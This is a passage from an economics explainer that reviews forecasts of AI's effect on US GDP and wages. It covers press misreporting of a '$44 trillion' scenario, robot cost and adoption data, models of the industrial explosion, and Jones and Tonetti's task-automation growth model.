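GDP rises much more than TFP in the extreme scenario because firms need computers and other equipment to do the work that people used to do. The capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI. Under the same assumptions about AI, both the size of this increase and whether wages rise or fall depend on how readily investors supply capital when returns rise. The model assumes that capital increases by 3% for every 1% rise in what firms pay to use it. If capital increased by only 1%, GDP would be 21% higher than without AI instead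 of 32%, and the average wage would be 9% lower instead of 10% higher. With unlimited capital at an unchanged return, GDP would be 43% higher and the average wage 30% higher.

Wages outside cognitive work rise because σ is 0.5. When AI makes cognitive work cheap, the economy needs more of the work that AI can't do, and too few people can move into it quickly. Total labour income barely changes, while capital income rises by 81%. The split between lower pay and lost jobs for cognitive workers depends on how quickly wages adjust. If they adjusted immediately, cognitive wages would be 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, compared with 17.9% in the main version.

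### How the extreme scenario became "$44 trillion"

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok that, in one internal model, US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spread through the economy in the coming year. Financial Express, which reported the remark, explained that the figure, $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices, was not a prediction. GDP is $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario and $36.3 trillion in the substantial one.

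Other reports were less careful. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says AI can boost U.S. GDP by 32%* mentioned that the figure depended on rapid adoption but called the scenarios Anthropic's "prediction", and Yeni Şafak's *AI to boost US economy 32% by 2030 but widen wealth gap* stated the extreme result as fact in its headline. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* said that output could "nearly double", although a rise from $30 trillion to $44 trillion is less than 50%. The model has GDP reaching about $33.5 trillion without AI, so AI accounts for about $11 trillion of the $44 trillion.

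In the paper's scenario, AI does just under half of cognitive work, and 90% of that without a worker. The reports also exaggerated this share, which Financial Express described as almost all knowledge-based tasks. The scenario reaches 15% growth without humanoid robots, whereas Yeni Şafak reported Elon Musk as saying that such growth would come once they entered mass production.

### Inputs measured on older models

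Most of the evidence behind Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's inputs dates from 2023 and early 2024. AI's ability to do paid cognitive work has improved greatly since then. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

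METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, and many economics papers take longer than a year to be published.

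These results suggest that a 27% saving is too low for many tasks, since an agent that completes a whole project saves far more labour than a chatbot that helps a person write faster. But they can't be put directly into the formula, because freelance projects are more self-contained than most office work, and a client who can't tell which four projects in ten will succeed still has to check all ten. METR's 50% success rate is also too low for work where mistakes are expensive.

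Suppose only the inputs for AI's abilities change, with exposure rising to 50% and cost savings to 55%, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, while profitable automation and the labour share stay at Acemoglu's figures. The formula then gives a TFP gain of 3.4% over ten years, which is five times Acemoglu's estimate but still only about a third of a percentage point a year. A much larger gain would require firms to use AI for far more than 23% of the work it could do.

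Acemoglu makes a similar point in defence of the original forecast. According to Inc. Russia, he acknowledged in a recent essay that models had improved faster than he and other experts expected, but said few applications were easy for firms to adopt. He still expects AI to take over about 5% of work within ten years and raise GDP by about 1.5%. According to a summary of their working paper quoted in Brothers Judd Blog's *Subtracting Labor and Energy Costs…* (2026), Verschuere and Cameron argue that economists pay too much attention to AI's current abilities and too little to how fast it spreads and how much of each job it can eventually reach. They project long-run output gains of about $2 trillion.

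### How quickly firms adopt AI

Electricity is the usual example of slow adoption. Central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but by the 1920s only half of factories and homes used electricity. At first, factories kept the layout they had used with water power, in which one long rotating shaft drove every machine. Owners could not rearrange the factory floor and build assembly lines until the 1910s, when small electric motors let each machine run independently. Aghion and Bunel estimate that the productivity gains came about thirty years after the invention.

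They base a second forecast on history. European labour productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in 1921–1932, as electricity spread. In the United States it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% with computers and the internet in 1996–2007. A similar increase from AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Both earlier increases were temporary, and growth afterwards fell below its previous rate.

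The timing of this forecast depends on the starting date. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so they expect gains within a few years of 2024. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, since firms can use it on computers they already own, though they still have to reorganise their work around it.

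Reorganisation may reduce measured productivity at first, because firms spend time and money on training staff and changing how they work before they see the benefits. Economist Erik Brynjolfsson calls this pattern the productivity J-curve. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports his claim that the United States has begun to reap the benefits, with productivity growth of about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. But the article adds that spending on AI infrastructure could explain much of the GDP growth, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

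Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that AI has had only a small effect on total productivity growth so far and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. The J-curve can't settle the disagreement, because we would expect weak productivity figures both from firms preparing for large gains and from firms that will never get them.

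Adoption figures depend on what is measured. According to Census Bureau data cited by Korinek and colleagues, 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Klement's *High hopes* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found that 69% of firms used AI. Average use was only 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week. The executives reported a total productivity gain of about 0.3% over three years, close to the pace Acemoglu estimates, but expected 1.4% over the next three.

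Low use in 2026 is consistent with all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, because adoption in each follows an S-shaped curve from the same starting point of 10%. Their equation implies that by mid-2027 firms would use AI for 12% of the work it affects in the modest scenario, 16% in the substantial one and 19% in the extreme one. By mid-2028 the figures would be 15%, 24% and 33%. No survey measures this share directly, and the starting point is a judgement based on the share of firms that use AI. An error of a few points in the starting point would be enough to make one scenario look like another in 2027, but probably not to make the modest one look like the extreme one in 2028.

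## Forecasting the automation of physical work

The cognitive occupations in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios exclude 38% of US workers. Most of these workers do physical work, so a forecast that runs much past 2030 needs an estimate of when machines will do that work too. Physical automation will probably spread more slowly than software, because someone has to build, deliver and maintain every robot.

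### What industrial robots did to jobs and productivity

The best evidence comes from robots that factories already use. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) estimates how industrial robots affected local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. It defines an industrial robot as a machine that works without an operator and that firms can reprogram for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. US firms added about one such robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007.

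The robot data were broken down by industry, so Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated each area's exposure from its mix of industries. For example, if car makers nationally added 20 robots per thousand workers, an area with a tenth of its jobs in car plants would get an exposure of 2 robots per thousand workers from that industry. According to MIT Sloan, the study compared 722 areas to see whether the more exposed ones did worse.

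An industry might buy robots because it is already in trouble, and a study could then wrongly attribute its job losses to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore relied on the part of US robot adoption that matched adoption by the same industries in Europe. This doesn't help if the same problem hit an industry on both continents. But the results were similar when they controlled for imports from China, and the areas more exposed to robots had not been doing worse before 1990.

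One more robot in an area meant about six fewer jobs there. The national effect is harder to estimate because robots also make goods cheaper for buyers everywhere else, and the same local evidence can support national estimates that differ by almost a factor of two. Acemoglu and Restrepo's preferred figure, which allows for trade between areas, is 5.6 jobs lost per robot. The figure is 3 if only losses in the industries that use the most robots are counted. Equivalently, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. The later journal version gives 3.3 jobs lost per robot and a wage fall of about 0.4%, according to Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace*.

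In *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015), Graetz and Michaels looked at 14 industries in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007. Their final estimate, in *Robots at Work* (2018), is that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 5% over the period. They found no significant effect on total hours worked, though low-skilled workers lost jobs.

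The two studies' findings on employment seem to conflict, perhaps because one compares areas and the other compares industries. When a car plant cuts its workforce, nearby shops and restaurants lose customers, and only the comparison between areas picks up those losses.

The productivity effect has also weakened over time. Extending the data to 2017 and adding countries gives similar results for the early years, but the effect of extra robots in the latest decade is only about a quarter to a third as large. Firms probably put their first robots where they helped most. A forecaster who extrapolates the 0.36 points is likely to overestimate the productivity gains from adding more of the same machines.

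Forecasts of the number of industrial robots have been quite accurate. In 2015 the Boston Consulting Group thought there could be 4 to 6 million by 2025, and there were 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. But these robots do a narrow range of work, such as welding, so they are little help in predicting when a robot will be able to rewire a house. When Acemoglu and Restrepo wrote, the car industry had 39% of them and electronics another 19%. Even in manufacturing, the world average is only 152 robots per 10,000 employees, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026).

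### Comparing a robot with a worker

To forecast the automation of other physical work, we need to know what share of all wages pays for it, how reliably robots can do it outside controlled settings, what a useful hour of robot work costs, and how fast manufacturers can produce the robots.

The cost comparison is the easiest to work through:

Cost of replacing one hour of human work = (robot cost per hour + cost of human help per hour) / robot's speed relative to a person

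A robot's hourly cost is its purchase price divided by its lifetime in years, plus yearly upkeep, all divided by the useful hours it works in a year.

NEO, a humanoid robot for the home from the Norwegian company 1X, costs $20,000 on pre-order or $499 a month, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026). If it lasts five years, needs upkeep of 10% of its price each year and works 2,000 hours a year, like a full-time employee, each hour costs $3. Renting it for the same number of hours also costs $3 an hour. If it works at half human speed and needs six minutes of help per hour from someone who costs $30 an hour, replacing an hour of human work takes two robot hours and costs $12.

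The table shows what happens when each input gets twice as bad, and how bad that input would have to get before the robot cost as much as a $30 worker.

| Input | Starting value | Cost if twice as bad | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to a person | 50% | $24 | 20% |
| Price | $20,000 | $18 | $80,000 |
| Useful hours a year | 2,000 | $18 | 500 |
| Human help per hour | 6 minutes | $18 | 24 minutes |
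| Lifetime | 5 years | $16 | 11 months |

Speed matters most, because a slow robot needs more machine time and more supervision for the same work. Price still matters for heavier machines. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, by Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, puts the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $200,000, the robot in the example would cost $66 per hour of human work replaced, or $21 if it ran for 8,000 hours a year.

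How much human help a robot needs depends on how often it fails. In an 11-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, humanoids from the US company Figure AI loaded over 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. At that rate, if a person needs five minutes to sort out each failure, six minutes of help an hour allows for one failure in 60 parts, and the break-even value of 24 minutes allows for one in 15. A robot that gets 98% of parts right is therefore cheap, while one that gets 93% right saves no money. This assumes that a failure takes only five minutes of someone's time, but one that stops an assembly line or injures a patient costs far more.

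Optimistic forecasts tend to leave out these problems. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks, which is correct if the robot works around the clock at human speed with no help. With the hours, speed and help from the example above, it would take 17 months.

Existing robots also haven't spread widely, despite their low prices. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations of industrial robots at $16.7 billion, which comes to roughly $30,000 a robot. Binder points out that these arms have long been stronger and more precise than people, but programming every movement in advance was very expensive.

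To estimate the economic gain from a saving per hour, we need physical work's share of wages. If the 38% of US workers outside cognitive occupations earn 70% as much as the rest, on average, they receive about 30% of all wages. That is 18% of GDP at a labour share of 60%. If robots took over half of this work at $12 an hour instead of $30, the formula from the previous section would give a TFP gain of 5.4%. Spread over 15 years, that is about 0.35 percentage points a year. The 30% is a rough estimate, because some jobs combine cognitive and physical work. Nurses count as cognitive workers in Korinek and colleagues' model, but replacing them would require robots that can lift and bathe patients.

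### Robots in late 2026

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and China installed 59% of them. Sales of professional service robots, most often used for moving goods, grew faster, by 24% to almost 250,000. The International Federation of Robotics expects factories to install 655,000 industrial robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7% a year. Its forecasts can be too low, as when it predicted 575,000 for 2025.

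Humanoid robot shipments are growing much faster, from a far smaller base. The consultancy Omdia estimates that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 from one research firm, over 22,000 from another, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counts only Chinese manufacturers. The head of another Chinese industry body puts China's shipments at over 40,000, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Definitions may explain part of the difference. The manufacturer Unitree objects to its rival Agibot counting robots that have a human-like upper body but move on wheels, according to Xataka's *Los envíos de robots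 humanoides se han triplicado* (2026).

Most of these robots don't do the work that growth forecasts are about. Of the 22,000 that the research firm Counterpoint counted, 34% went to entertainment, 27% to research and collecting data for training other robots, and 19% to guiding visitors in public places. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, or about 3,900 robots in total, compared with roughly 300,000 industrial robots in a typical half-year.

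Some humanoid robots do real factory work. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, describes Agibot machines working on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. A two-armed robot on wheels from Galbot has also passed acceptance tests on a line at the battery maker CATL. But the BMW trial averaged under four robot hours a day, and robots still struggle to plan ahead in long, complicated tasks.

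Most forecasts of humanoid robot sales come from companies with a financial interest in the industry. Tesla aims to make a million robots a year, but it also wants investors to value it as a robot company. Morgan Stanley, which can earn fees when robot makers raise money, increased its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000 robots, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026). Counterpoint, which sells research to the industry, expects more than 50,000 worldwide, according to *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (The Standard, 2026). If the higher Chinese counts for the first half of the year are right, both forecasts are too low.

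The International Federation of Robotics does not expect humanoids to become general factory or household helpers in the near or medium term. Its members include manufacturers of the industrial robots that humanoids might replace, so it has a stake in the forecast. But its explanation is sensible. Factory work is mostly repetitive and needs speed and millimetre precision, which ordinary industrial robots already provide.

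Humanoid robots could still matter for the economy within 15 years if shipments keep growing quickly. About 60 million Americans work outside cognitive occupations. If manufacturers make 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double production every year, they will have made 60 million by 2036. The research firm Smart Analytics Global expects sales to rise from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). If production grew at that rate, 70% a year, the total would reach 60 million by 2038. At 20% a year, it would take until 2056. These dates don't account for wear and tear or demand from other countries, and they hold only if the robots are good enough for people to want 60 million of them.

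### Moravec's paradox in a growth model

Robots have lagged behind software for a long time. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks people find easy, such as seeing, walking and handling objects, are harder to automate than tasks people find hard, such as mathematics. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, fits recent experience well, since AI systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures while robots are still learning to fold laundry.

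*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds the paradox to a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In Restrepo's model, computers with enough computing power can do any task that matters for growth, and labour's share of income eventually falls to zero. Bara assumes that physical tasks need far more computing power than cognitive ones.

Let α be the computation needed to replace one hour of human work, L the hours of work to replace each year, and Q the computing power available. Machines can take over a type of work when Q reaches α × L. In Bara's example, Q starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows continuously at 20% a year, or about 22% with annual compounding. The waiting time is therefore

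ln(α × L / 10^22) / 0.2 years.

Bara sets L at a billion hours, and α at 10^14 operations for cognitive work and 10^21 for physical work. Cognitive work then needs 10^23 operations a year, which computers reach after 11.5 years, and physical work needs 10^30, which they reach after 92 years.

None of these numbers comes from measuring how robots improve, and changing any of them moves the dates a lot:

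| Assumption | Years to automate cognitive work | Years to automate physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Bara's example | 11.5 | 92 |
| Physical work needs 100 times as much computation as cognitive work, not 10 million times | 11.5 | 35 |
| Computing power doubles every year | 3.3 | 27 |
| Machines replace 150 million full-time workers, not 500,000 | 40 | 121 |
| Computers start at 10^22 operations a second, not a year | 0 | 6 |

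Bara's sources estimate that reasoning takes 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second and physical skills take 10^15 to 10^18. Physical skills could therefore take anywhere from 100 to 10 million times as much computation as reasoning, and the example uses the top of that range. A billion hours is a year's work for 500,000 people, less than 1% of the US workforce.

The 92 years in the last row of the table result from a unit error and should not be used in forecasts. Bara first gives the world's AI computing capacity as about 10^22 operations a second, then uses the same number as operations a year, which is too low by a factor of about 32 million. If this is corrected and everything else stays the same, computers can already replace all the cognitive work in the example, and physical work follows in about six years.

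The example also holds α fixed, although better methods keep reducing the computation that AI needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold a year. If the computation needed for physical skills fell at that rate relative to that needed for cognitive ones, even a ten-million-fold gap would close in about 15 years.

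Bara's more useful result is that as long as people have to do the physical work, they keep a share of national income however much computing power grows. In the example, labour's share falls from 100% to 50% once machines do the cognitive work, and to zero once they do the physical work as well. The 50% follows from setting σ at 1 and giving the two kinds of work equal weight. With σ below 1, physical workers' share would rise as cognitive work became plentiful.

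### Robots that build robots

Moravec's paradox is a reason to expect a long delay between automating cognitive and physical work. The opposing argument is that the delay would be short, because AI that could do all cognitive work could also solve the remaining problems in robotics. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how this might happen. At first, AI designs machines and directs human workers. For example, an inexperienced worker with a camera and an earpiece might install wiring while an AI watches and gives instructions. Later, robots replace the workers and start building more robots.

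Binder argues that robot hardware is already good enough for skilled work because people can do such work with it by remote control. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. Automating this work would then only require replacing the human controller. Binder thinks AGI could do that, since doing every remote job, including engineering and animation, already requires spatial reasoning and real-time control.

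The argument about hardware is convincing for many jobs, but the argument about control is weaker. A person operating a robot arm supplies the physical skill that Moravec thought was hard to reproduce, and an AI system might do nearly every office job without that skill. Binder's model also uses an estimate that about 10^15 operations a second match the human brain for both physical and cognitive work. That is at the bottom of Bara's range for physical skills, so Binder in effect assumes no gap between the two. The best evidence for Binder's view is that the methods behind language models have also begun to improve robots' dexterity.

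If robots can do all the work, how fast they could multiply depends on how much of its output the economy reinvests. Suppose an economy has $2 of machines and buildings for every $1 of yearly output, and 6% of them wear out each year. If it reinvests a fifth of its output, it adds 10% to its machines and buildings, loses 6% and grows by 4% a year. If it reinvests everything, it grows by 44% a year and doubles in under two years. Today most output goes to consumption because there would be nobody to operate so many new machines, but an economy with this technology could also build robots to operate them.

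Binder does this calculation for about 400 US industries, using government input-output tables from 2017 that record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method, used it in 1945 to project US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder adds the cost of robots and computers, assumes no new technology, and finds that the mix of industries that would grow fastest is mostly machinery, metals and construction. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* then lets production methods change.

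| Case | Time for physical output to double |
|---|---|
| Factories run at emergency rates and reinvest everything | 11 months |
| Factories run as they do today and reinvest everything | 15 months |
| The same, with robots and computing ten times as expensive | Just over 2 years |
| Half of output goes to consumption | 20 months |
| Production methods change to suit robots | 4 to 8 months |

A tenfold error in the cost of robots and computing changes the estimated doubling times by less than a factor of two. The estimates depend much more on the assumption that machines can do every job. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* argues that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. A comment on Forethought's podcast interview with Binder objects that the analysis shows an industrial explosion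 is possible but does very little to show how likely it is. Both points are fair, since the doubling times are forecasts of what would happen if machines could do every job.

They are also maximum rates for an economy already built for growth. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double its total production. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, whereas Smart Analytics Global expects half a million in 2030.

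### Materials, energy, factories and permits

Faster growth would use up the best mineral deposits, but mining is only about 1% of output. Binder estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment for the same output over the first few doublings, which would lower the maximum growth rate only from about 79% a year to 77%. Some metals might be a bigger problem. One reader calculated that extracting today's quantities of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Electronics manufacturers, which need gold, would have to use much less of it.

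Energy is a more serious constraint. Building an economy four times the present size with current methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* calls energy production the tightest bottleneck with current technology, because power stations take a long time to produce enough to pay for their own replacement. Binder accepts a reader's objection that the four hours of battery storage assumed in part 1 is too little for reliable solar power.

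Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. These delays matter more when the economy is growing quickly. Binder assumes that robot crews working day and night could build a factory in three to six months, and finds that even with that delay, output would double in well under two years.

Computer chips may be harder. In the comments on part 1, one reader argues that the most advanced chip factories are so complex, and their equipment takes so long to make, that extra spending might not speed them up enough. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but concedes that the tables could miss a bottleneck inside a larger industry. The reader's objection seems stronger for the first few years, because input-output tables record how much an industry buys, but not how quickly it could learn to make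 ten times as much of something that only a few companies know how to make.

The tables also leave out permits. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, lists regulation among the main reasons growth might not accelerate. A planning authority that approves the same number of power stations every year allows supply to grow steadily but not to double repeatedly. Binder answers that somebody would allow the robots, because factories would move to another state if one refused, and a country that banned them would fall behind its rivals.

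Governments have already started to restrict robots, though. An ninh Thủ đô reports that the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots, and their parts, in July 2026, citing national security. Chinese companies make the great majority of the world's humanoids, so the ban cuts American firms off from much of the cheapest supply. Binder expects rivalry between countries to speed up the build-out, but it can also slow the build-out through bans like this one.

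## Deciding how far unautomated tasks limit growth

Some work will probably still need people for years after AI can do the rest, either because robots arrive late or governments keep them out. How much that work holds back growth depends mainly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Economists often explain the problem with Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist argues that if the economy is like the shuttle, growth will depend on what other factors limit it rather than on how fast AI improves.

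### The gain from making some tasks infinitely productive

Jones and Tonetti extend the formula used earlier for the hospital to any number of tasks:

Y = [α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, and the α's are weights for how important each one is. Machines or people can do each task:

Yᵢ = (output per machine × machines) + (output per worker × workers)

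Within a task, a firm picks whichever is cheaper. Between tasks, substitution is difficult because σ is below 1.

Suppose AI makes a group of tasks infinitely productive, and these tasks accounted for a share s of GDP beforehand.

1. In a competitive economy, a task's share of spending equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. The tasks that AI doesn't affect therefore make up 1 − s of the sum.
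2. Since σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. As the output of the automated tasks goes to infinity, their terms shrink to zero, and the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value.
3. Raising the sum to the power σ/(σ−1), which is also negative, turns this fall into a rise in output:

New output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of labour's share pays for cognitive work. The last column shows the effect of automating all but 5% of the economy.

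| σ | Software (s = 2%) | Cognitive work (s = one third) | Nearly everything (s = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

At σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy only 2% larger, and the choice of σ makes little difference to that figure. For cognitive work, the gain ranges from 14% to nearly 240% depending on σ. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Jones in which replacing all cognitive labour, this time assumed to be half of all inputs, raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.5, replacing the same share would double GDP.

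If σ is low, AI can produce most of these gains without being infinitely productive. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in cognitive work raises output by 43%, close to the maximum gain of 50%. At σ = 0.75, the same increase raises output by 80%, which is a third of the maximum gain. A forecaster who thinks σ is high therefore also has to predict how good AI will get.

The formula also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the people already doing them, output would rise to about 1.4, 2.0 and 4.7 times its old level at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, instead of 1.14, 1.5 and 3.4. Many would be less productive in their new work, as an accountant might be as an electrician, so the real figure probably lies between these two estimates for each σ, before counting any new investment.

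### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use US data to estimate how fast machines have taken over tasks and how much growth resulted. Official statistics cover output, capital, labour and income shares, but not which tasks machines do. To find out, Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants, then used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports.

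For the car industry, Jones and Tonetti asked the tool to list 100 essential tasks, such as installing windscreens. Each task had to exist both in 1950 and today, and people had to be able to do it in principle. The tool then estimated, at ten-year intervals, what percentage of each task machines did. The automated share is the equally weighted average of these percentages. Across the private business sector, it rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which they call the automation rate.

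They combine this rate with the official data in a growth equation:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

The baseline is people's own improvement at their tasks, plus gains from other sources such as better products. In the data, labour's effective productivity rose by 2.3% a year. But when machines take over some tasks, the same workers concentrate on the rest and produce more of each, even if they are no better at them. At σ = 0.3, this effect accounts for 1.7% / (1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year, which leaves about −0.1% a year for the baseline. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

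This is a minimum if the automated tasks have at least average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption with Moravec's paradox. If the tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, machines will tend to take over the tasks on which people spend the most time.

On these estimates, if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, TFP growth would have been about 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a loss of 87%. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 would have been almost zero, instead of 42%, and further improvement in those tasks would have added very little. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1987, later TFP growth would have been lower by 57% in car making, half in retail and software, and 20% in computers. These losses are smaller partly because they had less time to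 build up.

The 87% is sensitive to σ. It falls to 57% at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134% at σ = 0.5, where a figure above 100% means that TFP would have fallen. The automation rate matters even more. If the true rate is half the AI tool's figure, the minimum gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline could account for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in this case, but their formula would guarantee a loss of only about 0.04 points a year, too little to support the headline result.

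An error that large is quite possible. Because every task counts equally, the result depends on how finely ChatGPT divides the work. A list with ten kinds of welding and one entry for management would show far more automation than a list with one entry for welding and ten kinds of management. The list also leaves out work that firms have eliminated since 1950, because every task on it must exist both then and today. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times, which will show whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent, but testing their accuracy would require checking a sample against historical records.

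### Simulating the next decades

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the economy from 2020 onwards. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas. These ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks, output rises and research gets more money. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. They run the simulation once with machines improving as they have in private business since 1950, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

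| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement relative to people's | 3.6 points a year faster | 9.5 points a year faster |
| Growth in income per person, 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth in income per person, 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income in 2040, relative to trend | 1.03 | 2.4 |
| Income in 2060, relative to trend | 1.13 | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

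An income 13% above trend in 2060 amounts to only 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year over four decades. The estimate was 19% in the January 2026 version of the work and 13% in the March version, and Jones gave 15% in a talk in May. In the May version of the faster simulation, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040.

The faster simulation has growth at 4.2% in 2020 and above 6% by 2030, but US income per person has grown much more slowly than that since 2020. Its timeline is therefore better read as starting when machines throughout the economy begin improving as fast as computers, with income becoming infinite about 40 years later. As in Roodman's equation, the infinity only shows that the model has stopped applying.

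### Why different endings look alike for decades

The long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital. On this path, income becomes infinite in about two centuries, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti. If people always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve, and workers end up with all the income. Jones and Tonetti also simulate a path on which the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In that case, capital's share of income stays a little above a third.

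If AI continues past patterns, nobody could tell these paths apart for about 75 years. People still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines take over 1.7% of the remainder each year, people will do about 10% in 2060, and their share will take more than a century to fall to 3%. Until the economy gets close to that point, it makes little difference whether machines will ever be able to do the last 3%. At the computer industry's automation rate of 4.2%, reaching that point would take about 44 years, or less if automation speeds up. A forecaster can therefore project income in 2050 without knowing whether machines will ever do the last 3% of tasks, but can't use data from 2050 to find out.

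Small differences in the inputs also change the ending. On the path where the human share shrinks towards zero, the result depends on the strength of the flywheel, which Jones and Tonetti write as Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth in income per person settles at

population growth × Φ / (1 − Φ).

If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite. Continuing past patterns gives Φ = 0.95 and, with population growth of 1% a year, eventual growth of 19% a year. At Φ = 0.8, it would be only 4%. Jones and Tonetti provide an approximation for Φ:

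Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

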